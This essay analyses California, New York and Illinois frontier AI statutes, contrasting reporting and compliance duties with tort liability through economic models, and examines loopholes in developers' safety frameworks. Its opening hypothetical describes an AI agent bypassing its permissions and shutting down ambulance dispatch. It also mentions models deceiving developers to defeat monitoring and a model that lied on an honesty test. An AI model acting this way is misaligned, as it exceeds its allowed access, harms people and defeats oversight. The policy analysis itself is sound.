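# The limits of reporting and compliance rules as substitutes for liability in AI safety

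## What do reporting, compliance and liability each demand of a company?

Frontier AI laws are statutes that regulate the companies that train the largest and most capable AI models. Three American states have enacted one: California in September 2025, New York in December 2025 and Illinois in July 2026. All three rely on disclosure, requiring a developer to publish how it handles the gravest risks, follow what it has published, and report certain incidents to a state office. The state can fine a developer that fails to comply. None of the laws requires a developer to compensate people its model injures. Any such duty comes from tort law, the older and mostly judge-made law under which an injured person sues for compensation. Critics of the new statutes argue that disclosure cannot replace tort liability, while defenders answer that it serves a different purpose and works sooner.

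Self-reporting requires a company to tell a regulator or the public about its own risks, failures or breaches. A compliance mechanism checks whether a company has and follows the required procedures, regardless of whether it caused harm. Liability is a company's legal duty to pay those it has harmed, and lawsuits enforce it after the harm.

### One accident, three instruments

Suppose a developer with annual revenue of two billion dollars sells an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, to a hospital group in Sacramento. The agent manages the group's servers. One night, to free capacity, it bypasses the permissions meant to restrict it and shuts down the software that dispatches ambulances. Three patients die before the staff notice.

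The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, sets reporting duties for "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heavier duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million. Before the accident, this developer has published a "frontier AI framework", its own written account of how it assesses and limits severe risks. It has also published a transparency report with the model, summarising its risk assessments. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it has sent the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its in-house use of models. None of these documents has to mention ambulances, because they concern catastrophic risk, which starts at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured,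 or more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident.

After the deaths, the developer must decide whether a "critical safety incident", which it must report, has occurred. Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury qualifies, but the act does not define loss of control, and the developer may believe that the hospital set the permissions wrongly. If the developer decides that the event qualifies, it has 15 days from discovery to tell the Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert the police or another suitable authority if someone's life is in imminent danger. The report needs to include only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain statement of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. The families cannot get the report through a records request because the act exempts such reports from the state's public-records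 law, and the office's yearly summary will be anonymous and aggregated.

SB 53 is a compliance mechanism too, because it requires a large developer to follow the programme it wrote. If that programme promised to test every agent's permissions before sale, a company that skipped the test would have broken the act even if nobody had died. But the company would owe nothing under the act for the three deaths if it had run the test, published its documents and filed its report.

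Only the Attorney General can sue over a breach. The remedy is a civil penalty of at most $1 million per violation, which goes to the state and does not compensate victims. The San Francisco Public Press, covering the new law in 2025, divided that maximum by the 50 casualties of a catastrophe and arrived at $20,000 a life. That figure makes the law look stronger than it is, because the penalty applies to a missing document, a false statement, an unreported incident or a failure to keep a commitment in the programme, and no part of it is tied to deaths.

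Under liability, the developer does not have to file anything beforehand, but the prospect of paying damages gives it a reason to be careful. It does not have to volunteer anything after the deaths either, but the families and the hospital can sue. In discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can compel the other to hand over documents and testimony, they can seek the test logs and emails that a short report to the state would leave out. If they win, the damages go to them.

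What the families would have to prove depends on the liability rule. Negligence is a failure to take the care a reasonable person would have taken, which harms someone who was owed that care, so the families would need to show what a careful developer would have tested. Strict liability makes a party pay for the harm its activity causes, however careful it was, so the main dispute would be over whether the agent caused the deaths. Product liability makes the maker or seller of a defective product pay for the injuries the defect causes, whether the defect is in the manufacture, design or warnings. Under any of these rules, the families could collect only what the developer was able to pay. A developer that could not cover the full damages is "judgment-proof" and has less to fear from a suit than the size of the harm would suggest.

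The families can bring such a suit today. The duties in California's SB 53 "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law", and New York's *S. 8828*, which amended the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, has the same clause. Neither gives victims a private right of action, which would let individuals, and not only the state, sue over a breach of the statute itself. Other legislation could take the ordinary lawsuit away. A safe harbour would protect a company from some or all liability if it met stated conditions, and federal preemption would displace state law, including state lawsuits. The three state laws do neither, so they are substitutes for liability only in the sense that legislators chose them in place of a liability statute.

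### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California nearly took a different approach in 2024, when State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, got SB 1047 through the legislature. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis of a later bill, summarizes the provisions. SB 1047 covered models that took 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to be able to shut a dangerous model down completely, hire outside auditors, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk. If a model caused death, injury or property damage, the penalty could have reached 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train it, or 30 per cent for a repeat violation. For a model with a $100 million computing bill, the first penalty could have been as high as $10 million, and that limit would have risen as models grew.

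The Attorney General could also have sought damages, including punitive damages. The bill tied the state's penalties to harm as well as to procedure. Although people remember it as the liability bill, on the committee's account it seems to have given victims no new claim of their own.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it did not consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. The objections that the committee quotes from his message do not include liability, and he wrote that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable."

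Newsom then commissioned an expert group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley. Its June 2025 report covered transparency, incident reporting, whistleblowers and independent evaluation. Its motto was "trust but verify", meaning that companies, which hold most of the expertise, design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and the government checks. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* noted that the report lacked any serious discussion of legal liability.

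Wiener based SB 53 on that report and was open about leaving out liability. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* reports that he ended one message about the bill with the words "No liability". After the signing, he again described it as a law about transparency, not liability (Nolan, 2025, *California governor signs landmark AI safety law*).

Amendments in the Assembly also cut the bill's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million, dropped contractors from the whistleblower protections, and removed independent audits, which would have begun in 2030. Losing the audits somewhat weakened verification, since outside auditors are the obvious people to do it.

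### The three state laws

New York and Illinois followed the California pattern. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's bill in December 2025, but only after negotiating an amendment, which she signed on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment cut the maximum fines from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million. Comparisons from 2025, including the San Francisco Public Press article, therefore describe a tougher bill than the amended law. The Illinois column below follows the summary in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

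| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act as amended | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; safety programmes and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Who must comply | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Same thresholds | Same thresholds |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
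| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Who sues for penalties | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| May individuals sue under the act? | Not over its reporting duties; safety staff may sue over retaliation | No | No |

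The California and New York laws require every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents, but the civil penalty for failing to report doesn't apply to companies with less than $500 million in revenue.

### The argument under test

The case against leaning on such laws runs roughly as follows.

1. The company writes the safety programme against which the state will judge it.
2. The company decides, at least in the first instance, whether an event is one that it must report.
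3. The regulator sees little that the company has not chosen to send.
4. The penalty for a breach is small beside the company's revenue.
5. A developer can therefore run a grave risk, or conceal one, at little cost to itself.
6. So accountability fails unless the people it harms can sue.

The statutes list ten topics but leave companies to write their own programmes. As the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection observed of SB 53, they prescribe no particular standard for what a developer discloses under each topic. The same design gives the company the first say over what counts as an incident, since it alone holds most of the facts.

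The claim about the regulator's view is well supported but not conclusive. SB 53 lets a developer redact trade secrets and security details from what it publishes if it describes and justifies the redactions and keeps the full text for five years. The San Francisco Public Press pointed out that the act gives the state no authority to read the redacted text, which SB 1047 would have given it. But members of the public can also report incidents, and safety staff can go to the Attorney General. The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' incident reports and may review those from the public. A materially false statement about catastrophic risk is also a violation, unless the developer made it reasonably and in good faith.

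The maximum penalty of $1 million is 0.2 per cent of the revenue at which a company first counts as large. Miles Brundage, formerly head of policy research at OpenAI, thought the penalties relatively weak, Nolan reports. The California Chamber of Commerce and two other trade groups told the Assembly committee that $1 million was excessive for a possible paperwork error. Both complaints can be fair, because California applies the same cap to filing a form late, for which $1 million is heavy, and to concealing a catastrophe, for which it is trivial. Penalties for several violations could add up to more, but hardly enough to trouble a company of this size.

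The final inference is the weakest part of the argument. Small fines and a regulator with limited information are reasons for larger fines and a better-equipped regulator before they are reasons for private lawsuits. An Attorney General who sues for a penalty gets discovery just as a bereaved family does. The argument therefore also has to assume that the state will continue to lack either the powers or the will to enforce. Recent history lends this some support. SB 1047 would have supplied many of the powers, but the governor vetoed it. Its successor's maximum fine fell by nine-tenths over a single summer, and New York's fines fell by the same factor. Two states over two years provide some evidence for a general rule about legislatures, though not much.

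Defenders of the statutes start with the problem of timing. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, argues that AI changes so fast that early rules may entrench policies that do not work, but that waiting leaves the public exposed. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence about risks that can inform later, better rules. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored the bill, makes the same case and adds that nobody yet really knows what the harms will be. Cuéllar, one of the Carnegie report's writers, co-led the expert group of 2025, so the report is not an outsider's account. It concedes that more policy should follow SB 53, and that California still has to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

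Anthropic, the only frontier developer that publicly backed the bill, gave the Assembly committee a different reason, writing that without a common duty, competing companies could face growing incentives to cut back the safety and disclosure work they already do voluntarily.

The timing argument is strong, because a lawsuit requires a plaintiff who has been injured. If the night staff in Sacramento had caught the agent before any ambulance went to the wrong place, no family would have a claim and no court would look at the permissions. But SB 53 would probably not require the developer to report that near miss either. Three of the four kinds of incident it covers require that harm has already happened. The fourth, a model deceiving its developer to defeat controls or monitoring, counts only when it involves a materially increased catastrophic risk. Most of the advance warning must therefore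 come from the programmes, the release reports and the confidential summaries, all of which the company writes.

Liability can affect a developer's behavior before anyone dies, because a developer that expects to pay damages later has a reason to test the permissions now. The strength of that reason depends on whether victims could trace the harm to the developer and whether it would have the money to pay them.

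## When could reporting replace liability in theory?

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, gives four factors that decide when a society should control a risk by lawsuits and when by regulation: whether victims could trace a harm to its source, whether the company responsible could pay, who knows more about the risk, and what each system costs to run.

Knowledge matters because liability lets the company choose its precautions and makes it pay for the resulting harm, which works well if the company understands its own hazards better than an official could. Liability is weaker when a company can't pay for the harm or is likely to escape suit. Escape is more likely when the harm is hard to trace, appears years later, or is spread across so many victims that none finds it worthwhile to sue. Running costs favour liability, since courts act only after somebody is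 hurt, while a regulator has to check careful and careless companies alike. Shavell (2012) added that courts applying a negligence rule should for this reason tend to examine conduct in more detail than regulators do.

Developers of frontier AI hold most of the facts about their models. Both this and the running costs favour liability. The other two factors favour regulation, at least for the catastrophes that the state laws address. Damage of a billion dollars or more could exceed everything a smaller developer owns, and a developer can blame the customer who set the permissions. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, gave similar reasons for regulating nuclear plants and carcinogens.

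But he used "regulation" to mean a minimum standard of care that the authorities set and every company must meet before it may operate. Rules on pasteurising milk are one of his examples. A duty to report sets no such minimum. A dairy that truthfully reported that it did not pasteurise its milk would comply with a reporting law and could keep selling that milk.

### Why Shavell would use both

Shavell's model makes the trade-off exact. Let x be what a company spends on care, p(x) the chance of an accident, which falls as x rises, and h the harm an accident would do. Society is best off with the x that minimises

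x + p(x) × h.

A company facing liability minimises something else:

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y),

where q is the chance that victims sue and y is the company's assets. If q is below 1, or y is below h, the company puts too low a price on the accident and takes too little care. The regulator in the model can compel care but cannot see each company's h. It has to set one standard for everybody, which is too strict for the safer companies and too lax for the dangerous ones.

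Shavell gives a numerical example in which each party knows the harm it could do, and that harm is equally likely to be any thousand-dollar amount from $10,000 to $100,000. With no liability, the best uniform standard requires each party to spend $86.12 on care. The table gives the result for three combinations of assets and the chance of being sued.

| Assets | Chance of suit | Better instrument if only one is allowed | Best standard when liability also applies |
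|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 |
| $60,000 | 50% | Regulation | $86.12 |

In the top row, the prospect of damages leads most parties to do much more than the legal minimum. The regulator can therefore relax the standard to $70, which binds only those who would cause less than about $13,000 of harm. In the bottom row, liability is so weak that nobody does more than the standard requires, so adding liability gains nothing. When liability is neither very weak nor perfect, combining it with a standard works better than using either alone, because each makes up for some of the other's failures. Charles Kolstad, Thomas Ulen and Gary Johnson reached a similar conclusion in 1990 by considering a different problem, companies' uncertainty about what standard of care a court will apply.

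In Shavell's model, which does not include reporting, the regulator sets the same standard for every company because it cannot see what each one knows about its risks. If companies reported their risks truthfully, the regulator could fit the standard to each company, and the main advantage of liability would disappear. Reporting could therefore replace liability if the reports were true and somebody turned them into binding requirements. SB 53 leaves the second step to the developer, whose own programme is the standard. In the model, a standard changes behaviour only if it requires more care than a company would have taken anyway, and a company writing its own standard has little reason to require that much.

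### When it pays to own up

The condition about truth has its own theory. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, consider someone who has committed a harmful act and can either report it or keep quiet. A person who reports pays a sanction r and faces no investigation. A person who keeps quiet faces a probability p that the authority will examine the case, discover the act and impose a fine F. Reporting is the cheaper choice when

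r ≤ p × F.

A person commits the act in the first place if the benefit is at least as large as the smaller of r and p × F.

The best scheme sets the sanction for reporting, r, equal to the expected sanction for not reporting, p × F. Everyone who commits the act then reports it, and the act is just as unattractive as before. The state saves money because it doesn't have to examine people who have already confessed. People who dislike risk also benefit, since they face a certain sanction instead of an uncertain one.

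All of this depends on the underlying act carrying a sanction. If r is zero, the law requires a report but imposes no penalty for the act reported. Every offender reports, and no one is deterred, because anyone who gains from the act will commit it, report it and pay nothing. In the model, reporting makes an existing penalty cheaper to enforce but does not create one. The duty to report critical safety incidents in the state laws comes close to this case, since only tort law imposes liability for the incident itself.

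Reporting is rarely free, even if the state charges nothing for it. The company may lose a contract, face a lawsuit, or have to withdraw a product while engineers repair it. These costs take the place of r and give the company a reason to stay silent. Suppose the fine for failing to report is $1 million, about the level of the state ceilings, and the state has a 20 per cent chance of discovering the failure. The expected cost of silence is then $200,000. If disclosure would cost $5 million, the company keeps quiet, and the fine would have to exceed $25 million to make reporting cheaper.

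That calculation slightly understates the law's deterrent effect because it treats the fine as the only cost of being caught. A company whose silence is discovered will probably also lose the contract and face the lawsuit. If discovery costs the company the same $5 million on top of the fine, the necessary fine falls to $20 million. With a $1 million fine, the state would have to catch more than five out of six silent companies. The conclusion still holds, although a cover-up that made the scandal much worse could change it.

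Raising either p or F strengthens deterrence, so a higher chance of detection allows a smaller fine. Raising that chance from 20 to 50 per cent would cut the necessary fine in the simple version from $25 million to $10 million. When Kaplow and Shavell extend the model to harms of different sizes, they find that the authority should most often examine those who report having done nothing wrong, and should examine those who admit to the gravest acts least or not at all. A state office that receives incident reports would therefore most often investigate developers who never file one. The finding assumes that the sanction for an admitted act generally rises with its harm, so the office would also need to set its penalties for reported incidents that way.

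Kaplow and Shavell acknowledge that people do not always report as the model predicts. The discount for confessing may be too small, some offenders underestimate the chance or size of the penalty, and others have private reasons to think nobody will find out. Some do not know they have done anything reportable. For example, a firm may not realise that a chemical it uses is a regulated toxin. Similarly, a developer may be unsure whether an event counts as a loss of control under SB 53, and a larger fine would do little to remove that doubt.

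Reporting can be useful even without penalties, because an early report of a toxic spill, for example, can help the authorities limit the damage. This is the best argument for a bare duty to report, and lawsuits have no equivalent. It applies only if the report arrives while the damage can still be limited and the office that receives it can act.

### When the harm is larger than the company

In a second example, a developer does not have to pay for the accidents it causes. It can spend $30 million on a safeguard that cuts the chance of a $2 billion accident from 3 per cent to 1 per cent, which would reduce expected harm from $60 million to $20 million. The safeguard would save society $40 million, more than it costs, so the developer ought to buy it.

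If the developer only has to file a report, buying the $30 million safeguard doesn't reduce its fines, because the fines depend on whether it files the report and not on whether the accident happens. Under strict liability, a developer that can pay the full $2 billion in damages buys the safeguard, because it reduces expected damages by $40 million. A developer with $1 billion in assets can lose no more than that, so the safeguard reduces its expected damages by only $20 million, from $30 million to $10 million, and the developer doesn't buy it. It would need $1.5 billion in assets before the safeguard was worth buying.

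*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) explains how limited assets weaken the incentives that liability creates. A person with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000. People who cannot pay for all the harm they might cause take too little care. Under strict liability, they also engage too readily in dangerous activities, because they would pay for only part of the harm, and those with few enough assets take no care at all. The gap between the harm and what the injurer can pay widens as the harm grows. A company worth $1 billion has no more financial reason to prevent a $20 billion disaster than a $2 billion one. This is a serious weakness in the case for liability for the largest AI risks, and better courtroom procedure would not fix it.

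A company in this position will not necessarily buy insurance to fill the gap. If the person with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses that he would never have borne. In Shavell's model, people whose assets fall below a certain level buy no cover. A law could compel them to buy it. If the $1 billion developer had to carry $2 billion of cover, and the insurer could check for the safeguard, a fair premium would fall from $60 million to $20 million when the developer installed it, restoring the full $40 million incentive. If the insurer could not check, the premium would be the same either way, so insurance would compensate victims but remove the developer's incentive to install the safeguard. Owners can also deliberately leave a company unable to pay accident victims by financing it with secured debt, which ranks ahead of the victims' claims in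 insolvency.

The example assumes strict liability, but a negligence rule can work better. Suppose a court would treat the safeguard as part of due care. A developer that buys it then owes nothing for an accident, while one that skips it faces a 3 per cent chance of losing $1 billion, an expected loss of $30 million. The $1 billion developer is now indifferent between buying the safeguard and skipping it, and a slightly richer one buys it. The incentive is stronger because taking care removes the liability entirely rather than just making it less likely.

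Later work casts doubt on this advantage. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan argue that negligence does better only under some conditions, and that either rule can do better once courts ask whether the missing care caused the harm. In the developer's case, one of the three percentage points of risk remains even with the safeguard. If courts could identify those accidents and excuse them, skipping the safeguard would cost the developer 2 per cent of $1 billion, or $20 million, in expected liability, and negligence would do no better than strict liability. *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, a reply to Shavell, reverses his ranking when care costs money and not just effort. Safeguards for AI models do cost money, which is a reason not to rely heavily on the claim that negligence solves the problem.

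In Shavell's model, escaping suit has a similar effect to being unable to pay. A developer able to pay the whole $2 billion would still skip the safeguard if victims had less than a 75 per cent chance of holding it liable, because 75 per cent of the $40 million saving is $30 million, which is what the safeguard costs. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan object that insolvency and escape from suit affect precautions differently, and may even offset each other when they occur together. On either view, liability may not work even when the developer is rich.

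A fine for skipping the safeguard could close the gap. Its great advantage over damages is that the state can collect it before an accident, while the company still has money. The $1 billion developer needs another $10 million of incentive on top of the $20 million from liability. With a 20 per cent chance of detection, a $50 million fine would provide it. Without liability, the fine would have to provide the entire $30 million, so it would need to be $150 million. This example illustrates Shavell's case for using liability and regulation together, but it depends on a fine for failing to take the precaution. A fine for failing to disclose the omission would not help, because the developer could disclose it and still save the $30 million.

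These models support making developers pay for harm, but the payment need not go to victims. A state penalty that rose with the harm would give the developer the same reason to buy the safeguard as damages of the same size, provided the state was as likely to pursue the penalty as victims would be to pursue damages.

### Other punishments, and mistaken courts

These models assume that nearly all punishment comes from the law, which is too simple. After a disaster, a company also loses customers and may lose good engineers. In the second illustration, a developer with no legal liability would still buy the safeguard if an accident would lose it $1.5 billion in business, because 2 per cent of that is $30 million. A large developer could conceivably lose that much.

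Reputation helps less with the judgment-proof company. If its $1 billion of assets already includes the value of its reputation, an accident that bankrupts it wipes out that value too, and customers' anger can't add to the loss. But a chief executive or head of safety can lose a career however much money the company has left, and may therefore be more careful than the company's finances alone would suggest.

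Customers can also punish a company only for what they know about. The most persuasive defence of reporting laws is that a statute need not penalise risk itself if it gives customers, investors and employees the information to do so. But the more harshly the market treats a company that admits an incident, the larger the fine needed to make it report. A legislature can ease this conflict by keeping reports confidential, as California does, but then customers never see them. A company cannot easily hide an incident from the employees who dealt with it, and if they are willing to speak, they raise the chance of detection without any increase in the fine.

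Courts also make mistakes. *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2013) argues that these mistakes make litigation unpredictable, and that the risk of an undeserved judgment discourages companies from entering a market or developing something new. Preventing this can be worthwhile when an activity benefits society more than it benefits the company. Under the paper's proposal, a regulator would gather information about how risky companies are and use it to set safety standards. Complying with those standards would reduce the penalties for a later accident or, in some situations, remove tort liability altogether. This comes closest to a theory in which rules made in advance replace lawsuits, but it requires rules based on what the regulator has learned, and a programme that the developer writes for itself isn't based on that information.

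Kaplow and Shavell also allow for regulators' mistakes. Mistaken examinations weaken deterrence with or without self-reporting, because some guilty people escape and some innocent people are penalized. But these mistakes make self-reporting relatively more valuable. The authority must examine more people to maintain the same deterrence, so it saves more on each offender who comes forward.

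## What loopholes can a developer's own safety programme contain?

SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the safety programme it publishes, but the developer decides which of its documents is that programme. Anthropic has had a Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) for managing catastrophic risks since September 2023. On 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before the act took effect, it published a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that no major developer had set out such a plan before. Anthropic said the new document would be its framework for SB 53, while the RSP would remain voluntary. OpenAI made a similar split on 28 May 2026, when it published a Frontier Governance Framework for the Californian law and the European Union's code of practice. OpenAI (2026) said its older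 Preparedness Framework was the foundation of its approach and included internal practices beyond what the law requires.

A developer can therefore break a voluntary promise and still comply with the act. Suppose it promises in its voluntary policy to stop training any model that could help make a biological weapon, but promises in its legal programme only to hold a meeting about such a model. If it holds the meeting and carries on training, it has followed its legal programme.

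In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher calls Anthropic's legal document significantly thinner than the RSP because it defines tiers of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. Gallagher writes for The Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and breaches of them. Anthropic describes the document as explaining its approach to safeguards, which doesn't contradict the criticism, since a company can explain an approach without committing to it. Anthropic says it keeps two documents so that the RSP can concentrate on the most important measures and not grow to cover every legal duty. A more general argument for the split is that companies would probably make fewer voluntary promises if all of them became enforceable.

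The act's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk applies to voluntary documents. A company that broke a voluntary promise and then publicly claimed to have kept it could still face a penalty.

### Weak goals and vague thresholds

SB 53 sets no standard for what a safety programme must contain, so a developer can comply by accurately describing a weak one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* is, on Gallagher's account, the stricter of the company's two documents, but it too contains promises that the company could keep without making anyone safer. Version 3.4 (2026), in force since 8 July, provides for a roadmap of safety goals, which the company describes as "not hard commitments but rather public goals". One early goal was to launch ambitious research projects on information security, and in April 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that it had achieved this goal by launching them.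 Launching a project does not by itself make a model harder to steal, and Anthropic replaced the goal with more detailed ones for the projects. Anthropic also promises to commission an outside review of its compliance about once a year, but the review "will focus on procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes."

In its defence, Anthropic says that fixed lists of controls proved too rigid for models that nobody has built yet, and that public goals push its staff to do work they would otherwise put off. In explaining the February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic (2026) also acknowledged that it could have exploited the loophole more fully by defining the safeguards for its higher risk levels in ways that "made compliance easy to achieve", but said that this would have undermined the policy's spirit.

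A developer's stronger promises usually apply only once a model reaches a threshold, a set level of dangerous ability. Anthropic concedes in the RSP that it cannot give "highly specific advance detail" on which tests will show that a model has crossed one. The threshold for automated AI research is especially important because a model that crosses it counts as "highly capable", and the RSP's pledges to delay development apply only in situations involving highly capable models. Anthropic has reworded this threshold several times.

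| Version of the RSP | What counts as automating AI research |
|---|---|
| 2.1, March 2025 | Two levels: fully automating entry-level research, and dramatically accelerating the rate at which AI scales |
| 3.0, February 2026 | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
| 3.1, April 2026 | The same doubling, clarified to mean progress in AI capabilities and not researchers' productivity |
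| 3.4, July 2026 | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost; or AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further |

In July, Anthropic also excluded a case that a reader might have expected the threshold to cover. Suppose AI tools double the speed of research, but progress without them has fallen to half its old pace. Overall progress is then unchanged, so the second test in the July version is not met. Anthropic argues that such a trend might simply continue, whereas the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. The argument is reasonable, but the company still decides what caused the change in pace and where the trend is heading.

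A model's risk is hard to measure. Anthropic reports that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing isn't strong evidence that the risk is high either. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. Anthropic says it has applied the stricter safeguards in unclear cases.

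Commercial pressure can bias a developer's assessment of its own systems. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original RSP, as saying it created an "enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He does not believe Anthropic made unreasonable decisions under that pressure.

A company can avoid even a precise threshold if it can decide when the threshold applies. In August 2025, Elon Musk's xAI promised not to release a model that lied more than 50 per cent of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, according to Gallagher, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9 per cent of the time. xAI argued that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. SB 53 was not yet in force. If it had been, and the promise had been part of xAI's programme under the act, the release could have exposed the company to a penalty.

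Google's framework is similarly unclear about what counts as a new model. Google promises fresh evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 it released an updated Deep Think mode for its Gemini 3 model, which scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 per cent. When The Midas Project asked about new evaluations, a Google spokesperson first said that Deep Think ran on the older model, so the existing ones applied. Google later said that it had run further evaluations and that they confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the release, Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro with separate documentation, which led Gallagher to suspect that the updated mode had been running on the new model all along. The same ambiguity could matter under SB 53, which requires a new transparency report only for a new or "substantially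 modified" model.

### Changing the rules, and watching competitors

SB 53 requires a large developer that materially changes its programme to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it does not require anyone outside the company to approve the change. Under Anthropic's RSP, changes are "approved by the Board in consultation with the LTBT", the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. The trust can advise against a change but cannot veto it.

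Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and some of the changes tightened it. In April it gave the trust the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers.

In an earlier amendment, in May 2025, Anthropic stopped requiring its stricter security standard to protect against sophisticated insiders. It activated the standard for the first time that same month. The company said that few employees could steal a model, and that the main danger was many people using one without safeguards. It considered this more likely to result from a universal "jailbreak", a method of getting round a model's safeguards, than from theft.

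The largest change came with version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic had previously committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next risk level. In version 3.0, the company made delay depend on its competitors.

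Anthropic now promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. It will then delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead." The second is when every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, in which case Anthropic will delay until it at least matches them. One capable competitor with weak safeguards therefore releases the company from both promises, and the company would find it hardest to pause voluntarily when racing such a competitor.

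Anthropic defends the change by arguing that one company's pause may not make the world safer. If careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace, and the careful ones lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic also cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which describes security against the most capable states as "currently not possible" and says it will probably require government help. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post about the change, Karnofsky adds that Anthropic had always been able to revise the RSP and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

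In April Anthropic added that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, a promise it could keep without ever pausing. If the RSP had been Anthropic's legal programme, SB 53 would not have prevented the company from dropping its pledge to pause, because the act requires little more than publishing the new policy and the reasons for it. Anthropic did that on the day the change took effect.

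OpenAI's framework has a similar exception. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another company releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided overall risk does not increase. However, once one dangerous model is on the market, it is easier to argue that a second adds little risk.

Companies sometimes slow down without a binding promise to do so. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI paused two weeks of training aimed at preparing its latest models for release, and kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold. It had found preliminary evidence that Astra, a model then in development, might meet its "Critical" threshold for cyberattack capabilities. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules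 after the Hugging Face breach* adds that OpenAI made a new form of monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs, even though it increases the computing they need by roughly 20 per cent. OpenAI's acceptance of delays and extra computing counts against the view that companies use their discretion only to weaken safety. But OpenAI also announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, which sets these thresholds, just as a model approached the highest one.

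### Redactions and honest mistakes

Anthropic's voluntary policy lets it redact more from a risk report than SB 53 does, because its reasons for redacting "include but are not limited to" a list that covers "other confidential business information". Anthropic must have an outside expert review a report about a highly capable model if the redactions would prevent a reader from judging the report's conclusions, but only once its own executives, its board or the trust have decided that they would.

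Employees provide another check, because they can compare the full report with the public one. Until July 2026, Anthropic promised to show the unredacted version to all staff with regular clearance. It now promises to show that version to at least 200 employees and gives the rest one with minimal redactions. It says this is because the company is growing and some information is too sensitive to share so widely. Anthropic also agreed in July to disclose every redaction in the public version, though it warns that many of its explanations will be very general.

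According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, SB 53's exemption for false statements made reasonably and in good faith came from amendments intended to meet industry objections. A developer must meet both conditions, so one that makes a false statement in good faith but unreasonably is not exempt.

A vague threshold widens the exemption. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automated research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. If a less candid company made the same claim after a similar assessment, the Attorney General would struggle to prove the claim false, let alone unreasonable.

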